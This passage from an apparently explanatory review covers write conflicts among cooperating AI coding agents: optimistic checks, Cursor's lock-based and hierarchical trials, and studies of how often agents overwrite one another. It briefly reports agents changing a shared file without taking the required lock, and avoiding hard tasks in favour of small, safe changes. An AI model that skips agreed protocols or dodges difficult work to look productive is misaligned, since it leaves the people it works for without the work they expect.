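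The check also took time. In a test with four agents making ten changes each, the median run took 131 seconds with the check and 38 without. The check preserved all 40 changes, while agents that overwrote one another preserved 10. Agents also needed more retries when many of them competed for one record. To give each change a 95% chance of success, developers had to allow 8 attempts with four agents and 28 with thirty-two.

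Preserving every change did not always help. When several agents wrote to the same text, 100% of the results contained contradictions with the check on, compared with 85.6% when later changes overwrote earlier ones. The check could make an agent read the latest version, but it saved every agent's contribution without resolving their disagreements about what the text should say.

### Cursor's twenty agents

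Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a larger and less controlled trial at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. Cursor's agents worked together on big software projects, including a web browser. At first they all had equal status and used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. An agent was supposed to lock the file before updating it.

The agents were bad at using the lock. Some held it too long or forgot to release it, and others failed while holding it. Agents also tried to take locks they already held, or changed the file without locking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. In a second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts the figure at one to three and adds that more instructions did not solve the problem.

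Many of these faults arose because the agents had to manage the locks themselves. A database takes and releases locks automatically, and rejects changes that break its rules. A lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time, would have released the forgotten locks, and a file store that enforced locking would have rejected the unlocked changes. With either one, agents would still have had to wait for a single file that they all needed.

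Cursor then replaced the lock with an optimistic check on each write. This was simpler and sturdier, but the agents still became confused about the work. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went long periods without much progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the hard parts.

Dividing the roles worked better. In the final design, planning agents break the project into tasks, and each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers. When a worker finishes, the system sends a report to the planner that requested the task. Hundreds of agents could then work at once, and the system reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour during a week-long run.

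Conflicts still happened, but Cursor chose to tolerate some of them. When it required perfect code before every commit, one small mistake could halt the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it. Allowing a small, steady rate of errors kept the work moving, and Lin suggests that an agent should clean up a copy of the code before release. This is reasonable for unreleased software, where a mistake does little harm until someone uses the program. It would not work for a shop issuing refunds, because an evening clean-up could not fix the duplicates already sent that day.

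Cursor's account includes no controlled comparison. The company changed its models, instructions and division of work during the project, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The claim that twenty agents did the work of two or three is still a useful warning about making every agent share one lock.

### How often agents really conflict

Most of the measurements above come from tests in which researchers made conflicts likely. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* also searched existing logs from multi-agent systems for cases where one agent read something and another changed it before the first had finished. The software could interpret 600 of the 1,242 logs and found no such case in those 600.

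If those 600 logs were a random sample, the true rate would probably be below 0.61%. But most came from systems whose agents pass messages or take turns, so few had shared records that could change at the wrong time. The missing half of the logs might also differ from the half that the software could interpret.

Agents can conflict much more often when they share records they can change. The same study ran 100 sessions with each of six sets of agents, modelled on examples in the documentation of popular agent frameworks. Five sets had no shared records that agents could change, and none of their 500 sessions had a conflict. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of 100 sessions had at least one conflict. The study also reproduced a real fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently erased another.

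Two papers by Khan give conflicting accounts of an audit of agent failures by Cemri and colleagues. *S-Bus* cites it as showing that consistency errors caused 23% to 31% of failures in LangGraph, a popular framework. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* finds no category in the audit that matches these conflicts. LangGraph is also not among the seven frameworks in the audit's public logs, so the percentages are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is.

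Even a real conflict may not change what an agent does. The study took cases where an agent had read a record before another agent filled it in, and reran the model with the completed record. A reviewer changed its assessment in all 43 cases, because it had been asked to review a document it had not yet seen. An engineer changed its solution in only 18 of 33 cases, because it could often work from the original support ticket. An editor writing a definition changed its decision in none of 100 cases, because the decision did not depend on what the editor had read.
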